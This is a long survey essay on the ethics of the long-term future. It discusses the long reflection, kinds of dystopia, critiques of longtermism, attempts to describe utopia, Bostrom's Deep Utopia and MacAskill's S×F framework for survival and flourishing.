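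Robin Hanson, an economist, points out that irreversible changes can come from many small choices that push society in the same direction until going back would be enormously expensive. Nobody voted to rebuild the world's cities around the car, for example, but returning them to their earlier form would now take generations. Hanson argues that preventing all such changes for centuries would take a world government far more intrusive than one that only had to prevent nuclear wars and pandemics. People would get used to a world in which nothing changed except the debate, and many would come to consider it ideal. If ending the reflection required 90% of people to agree, 11% could keep it going for ever. A reflection that never ended would be a permanent stagnation in Bostrom's sense, and so an existential catastrophe.

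A milder version of the reflection would avoid much of this. It could allow new cities, customs and medicines, and forbid only irreversible actions, such as launching self-replicating probes at close to the speed of light. That would need much less policing, but 10,000 years of drifting customs might change people's values more than any argument would. Still, even a flawed reflection could be better than the alternatives. If we would otherwise go extinct or let competition produce a future nobody chose, a few centuries of delay might be worth some loss of freedom.

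*The long reflection as the great stagnation*, another EA Forum post, raises the worry that people who stopped growing and exploring would get worse at thinking. Competition punishes bad reasoning, since a country that misjudges its enemies may lose a war and a firm that misunderstands its customers may go bankrupt. Without competition, the ideas that spread might be the ones that are fun to believe or that help people gain status. If the economy also stopped growing, people could get richer only at one another's expense, and would have a strong incentive to argue on moral grounds that they deserved a larger share. The post recommends that people reflect while they continue to grow richer and settle space.

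The post admits that it is unclear whether MacAskill's version would forbid economic growth. Competition also seems a poor way to improve people's ethics, since slaveholding empires won wars for thousands of years. More plausibly, solving practical problems teaches people to follow an argument and admit mistakes, and they would apply these habits to moral philosophy. One commenter noted that many of the most committed altruists formed their values in response to emergencies, and there would be none during the reflection. People might therefore come to care about different things, though not necessarily worse ones.

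The reflection might also fail to reach an answer. MacAskill hopes that well-informed people with enough time would converge on the correct moral view, if there is one. Stocker, drawing on Berlin, thinks some values may be incompatible. Athens gave a broad body of citizens political power and freedom, Sparta demanded discipline and military service, and no society could have had all the virtues of both. Stocker adds that philosophers tend to defend whatever their own society depends on, as Aristotle defended slavery, and that those of the long reflection might do the same.

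People wouldn't need to agree on everything for the reflection to be useful. If they ruled out half the futures they were considering, they would be less likely to choose a terrible one. But *The Long (Self-)Correction*, a later post, questions the assumption that we mainly lack time to think. Its author believes human beings themselves are unsafe. If so, a society that was cruel or afraid of dissent could debate for 10,000 years and only get better at defending what it already did.

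### Dystopias, by who wants them

Ord also tries to identify the futures we should avoid. He divides unrecoverable dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them, as the EA Forum's page on dystopia explains. Nobody wants an undesired dystopia, some want an enforced one, and most want a desired one.

A society could continue even if nobody wanted it to. The blogger Scott Alexander imagines one with two rules. Everyone must spend eight hours a day giving themselves strong electric shocks, and if anyone breaks either rule, everyone else must unite to kill that person. If one person stops, his neighbours kill him even though they agree with him, because anyone who refuses to take part has broken the second rule and will be next. They would all be safe if everyone stopped at once, but each person would have to be confident that the others would stop too, and they have no reliable way to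 arrange it.

Overfishing is a less extreme example of the same problem. Each crew gains by catching more, whatever the others do, but they all end up poorer. Bostrom's hobbyists could face something similar if every mind would rather play but those that play lose everything to those that don't.

Oceania in *Nineteen Eighty-Four* is an enforced dystopia because the Party wants it and can make everyone else obey. The EA Forum page gives North Korea as a possible example on the scale of one country.

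The page's example of a desired dystopia comes from Bostrom. People gradually hand over their work, and eventually everything else, to AI systems or digital copies of human minds. Computers might turn out to be incapable of consciousness. Or conscious digital minds might be possible but lose out to minds that calculate what to do without feeling anything, because those might need less computing power. The result could be a rich and intricate civilisation, much more intelligent than ours, whose members insist that they are conscious and that their lives are worth living. But nobody there would feel anything, so Bostrom calls it, in a sense, "an uninhabited society".

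This is a strange example, because it isn't clear that beings without consciousness can want anything. A desire theorist who counts a machine's goals as desires could say that the machines' lives are going well. Only the last conscious people want this future in the ordinary sense, and they welcome it because their successors seem so happy. Huxley's World State is a simpler case, since its citizens really feel content.

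The claim that a dystopia is a utopia with a hidden flaw fits only desired dystopias, because the people who suffer in the other two kinds can see the flaw. An enforced dystopia may begin with a plan whose flaw nobody noticed, as Popper feared, but its victims soon discover it. Even in a desired dystopia, the flaw may not be hidden, as Omelas shows.

The three kinds also call for different precautions. The people giving themselves electric shocks need a way to act together. Preventing an Oceania requires limiting the power of governments before someone like O'Brien takes control. Neither precaution would help against Bostrom's unconscious civilisation, because its founders could be free, well organised and mistaken about consciousness. The long reflection is supposed to catch such mistakes, but people could also talk themselves into one during it.

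Whether a world is a dystopia depends on which moral theory is true. A classical utilitarian, who wants the greatest total balance of pleasure over pain, might call a world a dystopia even if everyone in it permanently had the quality of life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries. If the same resources could have produced a thousand times as much happiness, that world achieves only 0.1% of what was possible. The table compares this verdict with those of an objective list theorist and of someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering.

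| Permanent future | Classical utilitarian | Objective list theorist | Someone who cares mainly about preventing suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone lives like today's most privileged people | Dystopia, if far more happiness was possible | Depends on how much knowledge, love and achievement was possible | Depends on how much suffering remains |
| Prosperous civilisation without consciousness | Dystopia | Dystopia on most versions | Possibly a very good outcome |
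| "Happiness machines" in constant bliss | Close to the best possible | Probably a dystopia | A good outcome |

### Does "potential" contain a utopia?

Recognising a dystopia may require a theory of value. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argue that the most influential writers on existential risk have been supplying one, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It combines three beliefs. Transhumanism is the view that exploring enhanced ways of living beyond present human limits has value. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should create as much well-being as possible, including by creating more happy people. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, we ought to choose whatever we expect to be best for the very distant future.

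Cremer and Kemp think that hardly anyone accepts all three. They cite a survey in which 23.6% of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that judge actions by their results. Only some consequentialists are total utilitarians. Cremer and Kemp accept that an unpopular theory can still be true, but they think it is dangerous for a whole field to rely on one unrepresentative view when nobody knows which moral theory is right.

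Bostrom refers openly to technological maturity, so readers can see his values. In the 2024 version of their paper, Cremer and Kemp argue that Ord has similar values and that his neutral definition conceals them. In the last chapter of *The Precipice*, Ord writes admiringly and at length about enhanced human beings and settlements in space. He also counts a permanent return to life without farming as an existential catastrophe, but doesn't explain why agriculture or cities would make us more likely to fulfil our potential. Cremer and Kemp suggest that someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality might not find such a future terrible.

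Ord has a fair answer to the farming example. People who could never farm again would have no hospitals and no way to deflect an asteroid, and someone who isn't a transhumanist could still regret that. But this answer still depends on a view about value, namely that medicine and safety are worth more than whatever people might gain by living in small bands.

The philosopher Émile Torres, another critic, makes a broader charge against longtermism, the view that we should be especially concerned with how our actions affect the long-term future. According to *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'*, an EA Forum post, Torres argues that longtermists are committed to total utilitarianism, and to transhumanism and space settlement as ways of increasing the number of future people. The post says that Bostrom does have some unusual ethical views but that Ord's definition doesn't depend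 on them. People who favour a long reflection want to finish it before settling space on a large scale or enhancing themselves. If humanity then decided to stay on Earth for ever and never become posthuman, that would not necessarily destroy its potential and could be one way of using it.

This reply is right on the narrow point that Ord's definition doesn't commit anyone to space settlement or digital minds, whatever Ord himself hopes for. Someone who thinks the best future is a green and peaceful Earth can use the definition without contradiction, and will want to prevent a deadly pandemic as much as any transhumanist does.

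The reply is less convincing about permanent decisions. Crary (2023), in *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, compares some longtermists' interest in enhancing human beings to twentieth-century eugenics. She names Bostrom and says that Ord sympathises with him, quoting Ord's remark that preserving humanity for ever as it is now may "squander our legacy". Ord doesn't say there that anyone has to be enhanced, and he objects only to ruling enhancement out for ever. But suppose that after the long reflection almost everyone votes for an unbreakable ban on altering human nature. They have used their potential well if unaltered human life is about as good as life can get, but otherwise they have voted for a desired dystopia. We can't tell which from Ord's definition or from the vote.

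Ord needs some idea of which futures are good, because only those are worth keeping open. He can't simply ask us to keep as many futures open as possible. A permanent end to slavery would close off some futures, and that would be no loss.

Cremer and Kemp think we can't reach existential security before deciding what our potential is, because we can't tell when we are safe if we don't know what we are protecting. They allow that nearly everyone would want to prevent extinction or a nuclear winter, and we can work on that without knowing what future people will value. But when making humanity safe means protecting one thing at the expense of another, we have to guess which they will care about. Bostrom, for example, has explored whether the world might need extreme surveillance to stop individuals from causing mass destruction, and to some people a world with that much surveillance would already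 be a dystopia.

Ord's definition therefore works well for extinction, reasonably well for a permanent collapse, and badly for dystopias that people want. Cremer and Kemp propose that researchers study the causes of extinction separately from the ethics of different kinds of society. They suggest beginning the ethical work with a list of dystopias that most theories of value would reject. Oceania and Alexander's society would probably be on it. The World State might not be, since a hedonist could defend it. People who disagree about how much suffering matters would also disagree about Bostrom's unconscious civilisation.

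Crary objects to the longtermists' whole method, which she thinks tries to judge the world from no particular standpoint. From there, she thinks, they can't see injustices that only make sense given their history. She also denies that we can coherently ask, in the abstract, whether adding happy people makes the world better. If she is right, Bostrom's enormous numbers of future lives prove nothing. But we don't need those numbers to think that a permanent tyranny would destroy something valuable, and a person who cares only about justice could accept Ord's definition for that reason.

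*Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* makes a similar point when it praises Ord for appealing to virtue and our obligations to the past, in addition to the number of future people. Cremer and Kemp answer that such reasons explain why extinction would be bad, but not why the distant future should outweigh the present. Their answer doesn't challenge the definition, but it weakens the case for making existential risk an overwhelming priority.

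### Who gets to decide

Critics of Ord also object to who makes the decisions, and this objection would matter even if his hopes for the future were right. The two issues are separate because a theory of value can be correct even if only a few rich people believe it, and a fair vote can choose a terrible future.

Cremer and Kemp ask who "we" is in Ord's statement that "we will have time to think". They point out that most researchers on existential risk work in Oxford, Cambridge or the San Francisco Bay Area, that billionaires and millionaires fund a disproportionate share of the work, and that the field already influences the United Nations and the British government. Its members therefore help decide which dangers get attention well before anybody holds a long reflection. For example, Ord considers AI the largest existential risk of the next hundred years, and Cremer and Kemp criticise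 him for recommending research on how to make advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. By recommending this, Ord accepts a risk on behalf of people who might have preferred not to take it.

Crary thinks the money also affects which problems longtermists notice. Wealthy charities can shape public life without answering to voters, and she argues that longtermists attract rich donors partly because they don't question the economic system that made those donors rich. She thinks this is why Ord and MacAskill discuss clean energy and emissions agreements but say almost nothing about deeper social change. Whatever one thinks of her politics, people who depend on similar donors could easily overlook some of the same problems.

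Ord's supporters can reply that the long reflection would give the final choice to humanity as a whole. That is a good answer about the ultimate goal, and it makes Ord's plan more democratic than Plato's, but it doesn't help with the decisions that come first. A co-director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk accepted part of this criticism in the discussion under the *Response*, though he objected strongly to the way Torres attacks colleagues. He wrote that a community drawn overwhelmingly from one background should not steer efforts to shape the long-term future, because it would probably miss important values and would lack legitimacy.

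Cremer and Kemp want larger and more varied groups to deliberate about which risks are worth taking. This would make it harder for a few researchers to impose their idea of a good future, and it might reveal values they had missed. But even a wide deliberation could endorse a desired dystopia. The *Response* also points out that future generations have no vote in our political systems, although they will have to live with our decisions. Including more people alive today would not change that, so somebody would still have to guess what future generations would want.

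## 2021–2024: attempts to describe a good future in detail

One way to guess what future people would want is to describe some good futures and ask people today whether they would like to live in them. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, tried this and reports in *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly* that none of his descriptions did very well. He also looked for social scientists who study which utopias people find attractive, but the only relevant field he could find, utopian studies, has its roots in literary criticism.

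### Dull, homogeneous and alien

Karnofsky thinks detailed utopias tend to put people off because they sound dull, homogeneous and alien. His example is *Walden Two*, a 1948 novel by the psychologist B. F. Skinner. Members of Skinner's community work about four hours a day and spend the rest of their time on music, chess or tennis. They raise their children communally, and their code of conduct makes it taboo to thank anyone personally. The short working day sounds like an improvement on most people's lives, but when Karnofsky pictures the place, he sees fake smiles and feels a vague pressure not to complain.

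Descriptions of utopia sound dull because the inhabitants have solved their problems, and much of what people do and talk about comes from having problems. Friends often become close by getting through something difficult together, and much humour is at somebody's expense. Yudkowsky's fun theory also began from the concern that utopias sound dull.

Detailed descriptions of a good future sound homogeneous because a writer has to choose a particular way of life, and any one appeals to only a small part of the population. Readers then imagine everyone living like that and suspect that people are being forced to.

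Imagined worlds sound alien because people value many things about their present lives that they could not easily list, so something always seems to be missing. Most people are also more comfortable with improvements made one at a time. Karnofsky thinks our world might horrify people who lived a thousand years ago, much as Yudkowsky thought it would frighten Franklin.

Karnofsky suggests that Huxley had an easy job in *Brave New World* because any detailed description of a future society makes readers uneasy, and Huxley only had to add to the effect. But some of what the World State does, such as depriving embryos of oxygen, would be just as objectionable if nobody described it. Dullness and homogeneity can also be real features of a society rather than just effects of describing it. If nobody in *Walden Two* may thank a friend, a reader who finds the place stifling has understood it correctly.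 Strangeness is weaker evidence that something is wrong, since it depends heavily on what the reader is used to.

### What the survey found

For his survey, Karnofsky tested the most appealing utopias he could find in existing writings, along with some he had made up. He recruited several hundred people through the online service Positly to rate the descriptions on a 5-point scale. No description averaged 4 or higher.

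The winning utopia was organised around freedom. Its central rule was "If you aren't interfering with someone else's life, you can do whatever you want". People could buy and sell anything and choose their children's education, technology had made everything affordable, and everyone felt happy and had strong friendships. A version without the sentences about wealth and happiness still came third. This surprised Karnofsky, because the respondents overwhelmingly identified with the political left. A utopia he had written around the role of government did very badly.

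People rated single features of a society much higher than whole societies. No hunger, no violent conflict and no discrimination by race or gender each averaged 4.5 or more. We should expect some of this gap, because a longer description gives people more to dislike. If 95% of people like each of ten features, and liking one doesn't change the chance of liking another, only about 60% will like all ten. The gap therefore doesn't show that people reject good futures.

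An average also doesn't show how much people disagree. A utopia that half the respondents rate 3 and half rate 4 scores 3.5, and so does one that half rate 2 and half rate 5. The second utopia would be a poor plan for the whole world but an excellent community within Nozick's framework.

The success of the freedom utopia is hard to interpret. People may like freedom mainly when they can afford to do what they want, and even the third-placed version implied that they could. The sample's political balance matters too. *Utopianism and Politics*, by Fernando, Jacobs and colleagues, analysed seven American and Australian datasets collected between 2015 and 2023 and found that, in the United States, strong liberals and strong conservatives showed somewhat more utopian thinking than people in the centre. Karnofsky's sample had few members of one of these two groups, who might have ranked his descriptions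 differently.

A survey like this is poor evidence about which society would be best to live in, because the respondents were judging paragraphs about societies they had never lived in. It can still help someone who wants to make a vision of the future popular, or show a planner that many people would resist a particular design.

### One step at a time

Karnofsky thinks that a writer who describes a utopia in detail runs into all three problems, but that one who promises only freedom and choice, as Nozick does, leaves readers with nothing to picture. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he tries to get around this by describing several worlds, ranging from very familiar to very strange, and letting readers find the point on that range they like best.

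The most familiar future is today's world without cancer. Readers can also remove anything else they think is clearly bad, such as hunger or racism. At the other extreme, everyone feels the greatest possible pleasure all the time.

In Karnofsky's intermediate world, nobody has to work for food or medical care, and people spend their time making and enjoying extraordinary art, games and science. One artwork is a simulation in which you live through fifty years of somebody's life, including a long marriage and a painful divorce, and then walk into a bar where the band is playing a song that fits the moment perfectly. People call the whole simulation a song. This world still has property, inequality and jealousy, and some people fail at the careers they wanted. Karnofsky thinks a slightly stranger version, in which meditation has made nearly everyone calmer and less envious, is already a little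 duller.

The last option is a waiting room with a door to each of these four worlds. Each person chooses a door and decides in advance how she will reconsider. She might remember the waiting room and come back whenever she likes, or forget it and find herself there again after ten years. Anyone can design a new world and add a door to it.

Someone in constant bliss might never think of leaving. A compulsory return to the waiting room would help, because she could choose while she was not in bliss. But ten years of bliss would have shaped her preferences, and she might go straight back out of status quo bias. The arrangement is also hard on anyone she leaves behind. If she marries behind the third door, her husband may lose her to another world when her ten years run out, and he can't know why if he has forgotten the waiting room too.

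Karnofsky doesn't expect anybody to choose a final design from this list. He thinks people will improve the world gradually through many separate decisions, which he considers a much better method than dreaming up utopias and arguing about them. A change that sounds awful when we imagine it happening to everyone may be welcome when people can choose whether to adopt it. His example is casual sex. Many people now treat sex about as lightly as Huxley's characters do, but nobody forces those who want monogamy to give it up, and Karnofsky thinks the change has been good overall.

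Even the cautious end of the range requires some moral judgement, because people disagree about which things are clearly bad. Bayesian Investor's *Book review* (2024) quotes a footnote in which Bostrom imagines technologically advanced visitors who want to preserve the Earth's ecosystem in all its splendour, including human psychopaths, whom they regard as one of its predator populations. Bostrom is criticising the idea that wild nature is fine as it is. Someone who agrees with him will want to remove predation, which will appal many conservationists.

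Small steps may also lead to a bad future. Suppose each generation takes a slightly stronger drug for low moods than its parents did, and approves of the change. After twenty generations, people might be taking something like soma, and they would still approve. Karnofsky thinks someone who lived through the past 300 years one step at a time might feel fine about the modern world. That is probably true, but she might also have felt fine about a gradual decline.

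He answers that people will choose differently, so some will refuse the drug and the others can compare. This works for choices that people can make separately, but doesn't help much with a decision whose results everyone must share, such as whether to create digital minds that could outnumber us.

The political philosopher Gerald Gaus raised another difficulty by comparing possible societies to a rugged landscape, in which two very similar societies can differ greatly in value. Suppose our society is worth 50 and a very different one is worth 90, but every small change to ours would make it worse. Someone who accepts only improvements will stay at 50 for ever. Gaus nevertheless distrusted plans to pass through worse societies to reach a better one, because we know far less about very different societies than about those similar to our own. The people who lived through the transition would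 be worse off, and the society we thought was worth 90 might turn out to be worth 30.

### How far a good future could exceed a repaired present

Karnofsky's cautious worlds may lead people to underestimate what is at stake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argued in 2021 that people often agree in principle that the future could be profoundly good, but then imagine something like today's world with its worst problems fixed. He thinks the difference between that repaired world and the best possible future is more like the difference between being asleep and being awake than the difference between a mediocre job and a beach holiday.

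Carlsmith divides visions of utopia into "concrete" and "sublime". Concrete utopias are specific and usually on a human scale, like his friend's hope of sitting on a giant pile of pizza and playing video games all day. Carlsmith worries that such visions are much too small, and he borrows a comparison from Bostrom. If apes had debated whether to evolve into humans, they might have listed unlimited bananas as the main advantage. We do have unlimited bananas, but the apes would have missed nearly everything else that people care about in a human life. Sublime utopias, such as the one in "Letter from Utopia", avoid this mistake by emphasizing how little of them we can understand, but they may then have too little content for anyone to want them.

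Carlsmith starts from the best moments people have had, when they felt intense love or saw something beautiful, and imagines going much further in the same direction. He argues that because these moments happened, we know life can be at least that good. He also argues that whatever makes them good depends on brains and bodies, which are physical and could be different. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and its signals travel at no more than some hundreds of metres per second. Both figures are far from any physical limit. Small changes in brain chemistry make an enormous difference to how life feels, and differences in brain structure and size separate us from mice. He concludes that a careful effort, over a very long time, could probably produce experiences far better than any human has had.

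The first step of Carlsmith's argument holds for single moments but is less certain for whole lives. Nobody has yet had a lifetime of the best moments, and some of them may depend on contrast with ordinary ones, like the first warm day after a long winter. Carlsmith could answer that people need contrast because of how their brains work now, which we might change.

Carlsmith's comparison between species gives weaker support than it seems to. A human brain has more than a thousand times as many neurons as a mouse's, but few of us think a good day for a person is a thousand times better than a good day for a mouse. More neurons probably make new kinds of experience possible, but how much more those experiences are worth is a separate question, as Carlsmith recognises. He says that if he is wrong, it is most likely because human values are small, meaning that we might be unable to care about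 anything much deeper than what we already have.

If Carlsmith is right, settling permanently for the repaired world would be a terrible mistake, and Bostrom's 2013 definition counts permanent stagnation as an existential catastrophe. He thinks people should leave planning the best future to a much wiser and safer species, and that our job is to make sure that species gets the chance.

### A catalogue of goods

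A year earlier, the AI researcher Richard Ngo had tried a more methodical approach in *Characterising utopia* (2020), on his blog Thinking Complete. He thought writers on the subject had concentrated on too few kinds of improvement. Transhumanists mostly discussed how long or happily individuals might live. Literary utopias such as *Walden Two* reorganised society but usually left out technology, and utilitarians reduced everything to one measure of welfare. Ngo therefore listed many ways life could improve, under three headings.

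For individual lives, he includes health, wealth and an end to the worst suffering, though he thinks something like mild pain might be worth keeping for variety. He also wants people to have new emotions. Our ability to enjoy music seems to be an accident of evolution, and our descendants could deliberately design similar abilities. Lives could have distinct phases, each hard to understand from the one before, as adulthood is for a child.

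The second heading covers relationships, which most people say matter most to them. Ngo imagines a society that works as hard to reduce loneliness as ours does on engineering. Friendships could last for centuries, and no parting would have to be final. He would like competitive people to turn their aggression towards sport, and status to be spread so that nobody is at the bottom of every hierarchy. For humanity as a whole, he lists a very large population, an end to war, scientific and moral progress, and perhaps new species descended from ours.

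He separately lists changes whose direction he is unsure about. Future people might have almost no secrets, or they might have complete control over what others know about them. They might merge their minds or value individuality more than ever. He is also unsure how far people should give up complex goals for pure pleasure.

Ngo admits that wealth can make individual lives better but relationships worse. As people become richer, they need one another less and have more time for zero-sum status contests. He doesn't know how to prevent this.

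His catalogue helps readers check a proposed future for omissions, which were Yudkowsky's great worry. A reader who checked the World State against it would find love, family, learning and moral progress missing. Carlsmith's method might not reveal such gaps. Someone who started from the feeling of her best moments and imagined more of it could end up in an experience machine, unless she also cared about what she was experiencing in those moments. Carlsmith says people could extend the method to relationships and communities, but "further in the same direction" is much harder to define for a community than for a feeling.

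On the other hand, most of Ngo's entries are things we already value, so he is more likely to make the mistake of the apes. He also gives the entries no weights, so we can't use his catalogue to choose between a future with twice as much friendship and one with twice as much scientific discovery. Neither his method nor Carlsmith's can be turned into a plan, and neither was meant to be, but Carlsmith's gives some reason to think the best futures are far better than the present, and Ngo's gives a rough idea of what they should contain.

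### Are people more likely to build heaven or hell?

In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill argued that very good futures, even if very unlikely, are more likely than very bad ones. People often bring about good things because they are good, for themselves or for others, but hardly anyone brings about bad things because they are bad. Those who cause great harm usually want something else, such as money or power. It is therefore much easier to explain how a civilisation could reach one of the best possible futures, which many people would want and work towards, than why it would devote its resources to producing as much misery as possible.

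There are exceptions. Some rulers have been sadists, and O'Brien in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* wants people to suffer. But sadists have to compete with far more people who would rather be happy.

The main objection is that terrible things can happen without anyone intending them. Almost nobody wants chickens to suffer, yet farmers keep billions of them in miserable conditions because people want cheap meat and eggs. A civilisation spread across many star systems might treat digital minds the same way if it found them useful and didn't notice, or didn't care, that they could suffer.

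This objection is strong against the claim that the future will probably be good overall, but weaker against MacAskill's narrower claim about the extremes. The very worst futures, like the very best, probably require someone to aim at them. A farmer who wants cheap eggs causes a lot of suffering, but far less than someone could cause by spending the same money only on producing suffering.

The probabilities still have to be weighted by how good and how bad the extremes are. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a future worth 100 and a 1% chance of one worth −1,000. The good future is ten times as likely, but the two cancel out exactly. Someone who thinks the worst agony is far worse than the greatest joy is good may therefore accept MacAskill's asymmetry and remain pessimistic. The argument also assumes that people who aim at the good have a reasonable idea of what it is, unlike the Controllers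 of the World State, who achieved the stable and happy society they wanted.

### *Deep Utopia*

Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia*, published in March 2024, assumes that everything goes right. He writes about "the problem we will face after we have solved all the other problems", a line Kirkus Reviews quotes in its review. The book takes the form of a week of lectures by a fictional older Bostrom, with handouts, fables and three friends who discuss the lectures at the public baths.

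Bostrom starts by sorting utopias by how much they leave for people to do. Astral Codex Ten's *Book review* explains that most earlier utopias were "shallow", because their inhabitants still had problems but handled them better. They might fall ill, for example, but they would have free hospitals. Bostrom's five kinds range from these to a world in which people can change almost anything, including themselves.

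| Kind of utopia | What people have achieved | What still needs human effort |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and culture | Good laws, customs and institutions | Nearly everything, because goods are still scarce |
| Post-scarcity | Plenty of material goods for everyone | Whatever work produces the plenty |
| Post-work | Machines that do all the paid work | Exercise, study and other things people do for themselves |
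| Post-instrumental | Machines that reach any practical goal better than people can | Only activities in which the effort is itself the point |
| Plastic | Complete control over their own bodies and minds | The same, though people could also stop wanting to be needed |

Bostrom thinks losing our jobs would be a fairly superficial problem, which he calls "shallow redundancy". Hammerton (2024), in a review of Bostrom's book *Deep Utopia* with the same title, explains that Bostrom's answer is a culture of leisure. Schools would teach children to enjoy art, nature, games and conversation instead of preparing them for employment. Bostrom supports this with historical cases of people who lived well without paid work.

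The deeper problem begins when leisure becomes pointless in the same way as work. You would not need to exercise to stay healthy, because tiny robots could keep you fit while you slept. Nor would you need to study Portuguese to talk to your neighbours, because a machine could edit your brain so that you woke up fluent. Bostrom calls this "deep redundancy". We do nearly everything partly for the sake of some result, and in this world effort would never be the best way to get it.

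In a plastic world, people could also remove the distress this causes. A man who felt useless could adjust his brain to feel useful. That would solve the problem if a meaningful life is just one that feels meaningful. Otherwise, he would only have stopped noticing that something was wrong, as Agnes would have if she had taken the contentment drug. Bostrom similarly distinguishes feeling bored from having a boring life. People could abolish the feeling, but their lives might still be boring in themselves.

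### What would still be worth having

Bostrom is optimistic about life in such a world. Pleasure would remain, and he thinks people underrate its value. Experience would also remain rich, since better minds could appreciate far greater beauty and understand far more. People could still do things they enjoy for their own sake, such as dancing. They could also set goals that required effort, which Bostrom calls "artificial purpose", and take part in traditions and relationships that give them reasons to do things themselves.

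Arena Magazine's *A Solved World* lists further possibilities Bostrom considers. People might try to make the universe more interesting, honour the traditions of their elders or seek enchantment. A friend could also give someone a "gift of purpose" by needing her in particular to do something. In an interview with the podcast Clearer Thinking, Bostrom discussed "quiet" values, meaning considerations that urgent problems now drown out. For example, nobody should worry much about honouring a great-grandmother's favourite festival while children are dying of malaria, but the festival might deserve a good deal of attention if nobody were dying of it.

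Bostrom also asks whether lives in a deep utopia could be meaningful. He reads the philosopher Thaddeus Metz as holding that a meaningful life must be directed towards the good in a way that produces value. People in a deep utopia would not meet this condition, because machines would produce all the value. Bostrom replies that a person can also be directed towards the good by loving and appreciating it, and that utopia would offer better opportunities for this than our world does. On Bostrom's own theory, a life has meaning if it has a purpose that takes up much of the person's time and energy and goes beyond their everyday existence. Hammerton points out that such a purpose need not involve producing anything.

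The example of a paralysed woman who loves her family deeply but can do almost nothing for them supports Bostrom, since most of us would hesitate to tell her that her life lacks meaning. But she would probably still regret that she can't help them, and that regret doesn't seem mistaken. Loving the good may be enough for a meaningful life, but it may not fully replace contributing to it.

### Do artificial purposes solve the problem?

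Artificial purposes already play a large part in ordinary life. A mountaineer could reach many summits by helicopter, but she climbs because she wants to get there on foot. Because her goal includes her own effort, no machine can achieve it for her, however good it is. Someone who finds most of her satisfaction in sport, chess or amateur choirs would lose hardly anything in a deep utopia.

Hammerton thinks others would still feel "the sting of the purpose problem". The climber can turn back at any time without making anyone worse off, whereas a patient may die if a nurse goes home in the middle of a shift. People in a plastic world could make giving up harder by implanting in themselves a strong desire to reach the summit. But this looks too much like Parfit's drug, which satisfies only the craving it creates. If a year of climbing is better than a year of taking the drug, the reason must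 be that climbing involves skill, courage and mountains, with the purpose itself adding very little.

The gift of purpose is more promising, because it makes somebody else's wishes part of the goal. A bride may want her father to speak at her wedding, and a better speech from a machine would not satisfy that wish. Her father has something real to do, and he can do it badly. This works only if the wish is sincere. If she didn't care about speeches and asked him because he seemed low, he would be like a small child whose parents let him help with the cooking. He might enjoy himself, but he would probably be hurt to learn why she asked.

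Sincere wishes of this kind are common, and a society with strong families and traditions would have more of them. They would give many people things to do that only they could do, but they would not replace everything. Agnes, for example, wanted children to speak a dying language and didn't mind who wrote the dictionary. People who care mainly about results would have to learn to care about something else, or accept that the results they wanted came about without their help.

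Bostrom can reply that the other goods of utopia, such as immense pleasure and beauty, would make up for a loss of purpose. Hammerton's best objection is that Bostrom never explains how to weigh these goods against that loss, which would require an account of how much each contributes to a life. Bostrom also doesn't defend his theory of meaning systematically against its rivals. A reviewer quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Bostrom's Deep Utopia* complains that Bostrom surveys the possible answers without choosing among them. In the final lecture, a college dean cancels the event just before the fictional Bostrom can reveal the meaning of life, which leaves the central question open after more than 400 pages.

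Arena Magazine objects that Bostrom never explores how anything other than humans would fare. This is a little unfair, since the book contains fables about a fox and a space heater, but its main argument concerns people like us. If most of the minds in a technologically mature civilisation were digital, their lives would matter more to its overall value than whether humans without jobs had enough to do.

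Hammerton also thinks many readers will wonder why they should care about such a remote problem. Bostrom answers that we may soon have to choose what kind of future we want, and that extreme cases help us find out what we value, much as a particle accelerator helps physicists find out what matter is made of. The second reason is persuasive even if nobody builds a plastic world. Most of us value our work both for what it achieves and for what it does for us, and we rarely have to ask how much each is worth.

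A society could avoid deep redundancy by refusing to let machines do everything. Whether it should depends on whom the refusal would harm. If doctors kept a machine that could cure a disease in an afternoon switched off so that they would still have a purpose, their patients would suffer, whereas a village could ban machines from its choir without making anyone suffer.

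## 2025: flourishing as the value of the future if we survive

*Deep Utopia* asks what would be worth having once everything had gone right. MacAskill's essay series *Better Futures*, which Forethought released in August 2025, asks how far the future will probably fall short of the best even if we avoid disaster. MacAskill defines Surviving (S) as the probability that we avoid a near-worthless future this century, and Flourishing (F) as the expected value of the future if we do. He argues that F has much more room to rise than S.

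### Deriving S × F

Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), the supplement to the series, defines value as the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. It splits an action's expected value into what happens before 2100 and what happens afterwards. Longtermists think nearly everything at stake comes afterwards, so the derivation drops the first part, which leaves out the deaths of everyone alive today. MacAskill still considers those deaths important, and says our special obligations to people in the present generally favour work on survival.

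The supplement then assigns a value of 0 to a future in which we don't survive. The expected value of everything after 2100 is therefore the probability that we survive this century, multiplied by the expected value of the future if we do.

But we might survive until 2100 and die out in 2300. Forethought treats such an early end as worth roughly nothing, because nearly all the value would have come much later. We therefore also need to survive for something like another billion years:

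EV(future) ≈ P(we survive this century) × P(we survive later centuries, if we survive this one) × EV(future, if we survive both)

The last assumption is that nothing we do now changes the middle term. It then multiplies the value of every option by the same amount, and we can drop it without changing which option is best. Suppose the middle term is 50%, and the future would be worth 0.1 if we survived. Plan A gives us an 80% chance of surviving this century and Plan B gives us 90%. With the middle term, the plans are worth 0.04 and 0.045. Without it, they are worth 0.08 and 0.09. Plan B is 12.5% better either way. If we call the first term S and the last term F, the result is:

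EV(future) ≈ S × F

### The scale from 0 to 1

On MacAskill's scale, extinction has the value 0 and a best feasible future has the value 1. A best feasible future is at the 99.99th percentile of how well we think things could go, so we have a one in 10,000 chance of doing better and scoring above 1.

The values in between come from comparing a future with a gamble between a best feasible future and extinction. A future worth 0.5 is as good as a 50% chance of each, and a future worth 0.1 is as good as a 10% chance of a best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction.

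Moorhouse and MacAskill call a future "near-best" if it is worth at least 0.9 and "mostly-great" if it is worth at least 0.5. They attach no special importance to crossing 0.5, since going from 0.1 to 0.2 is worth as much as going from 0.45 to 0.55.

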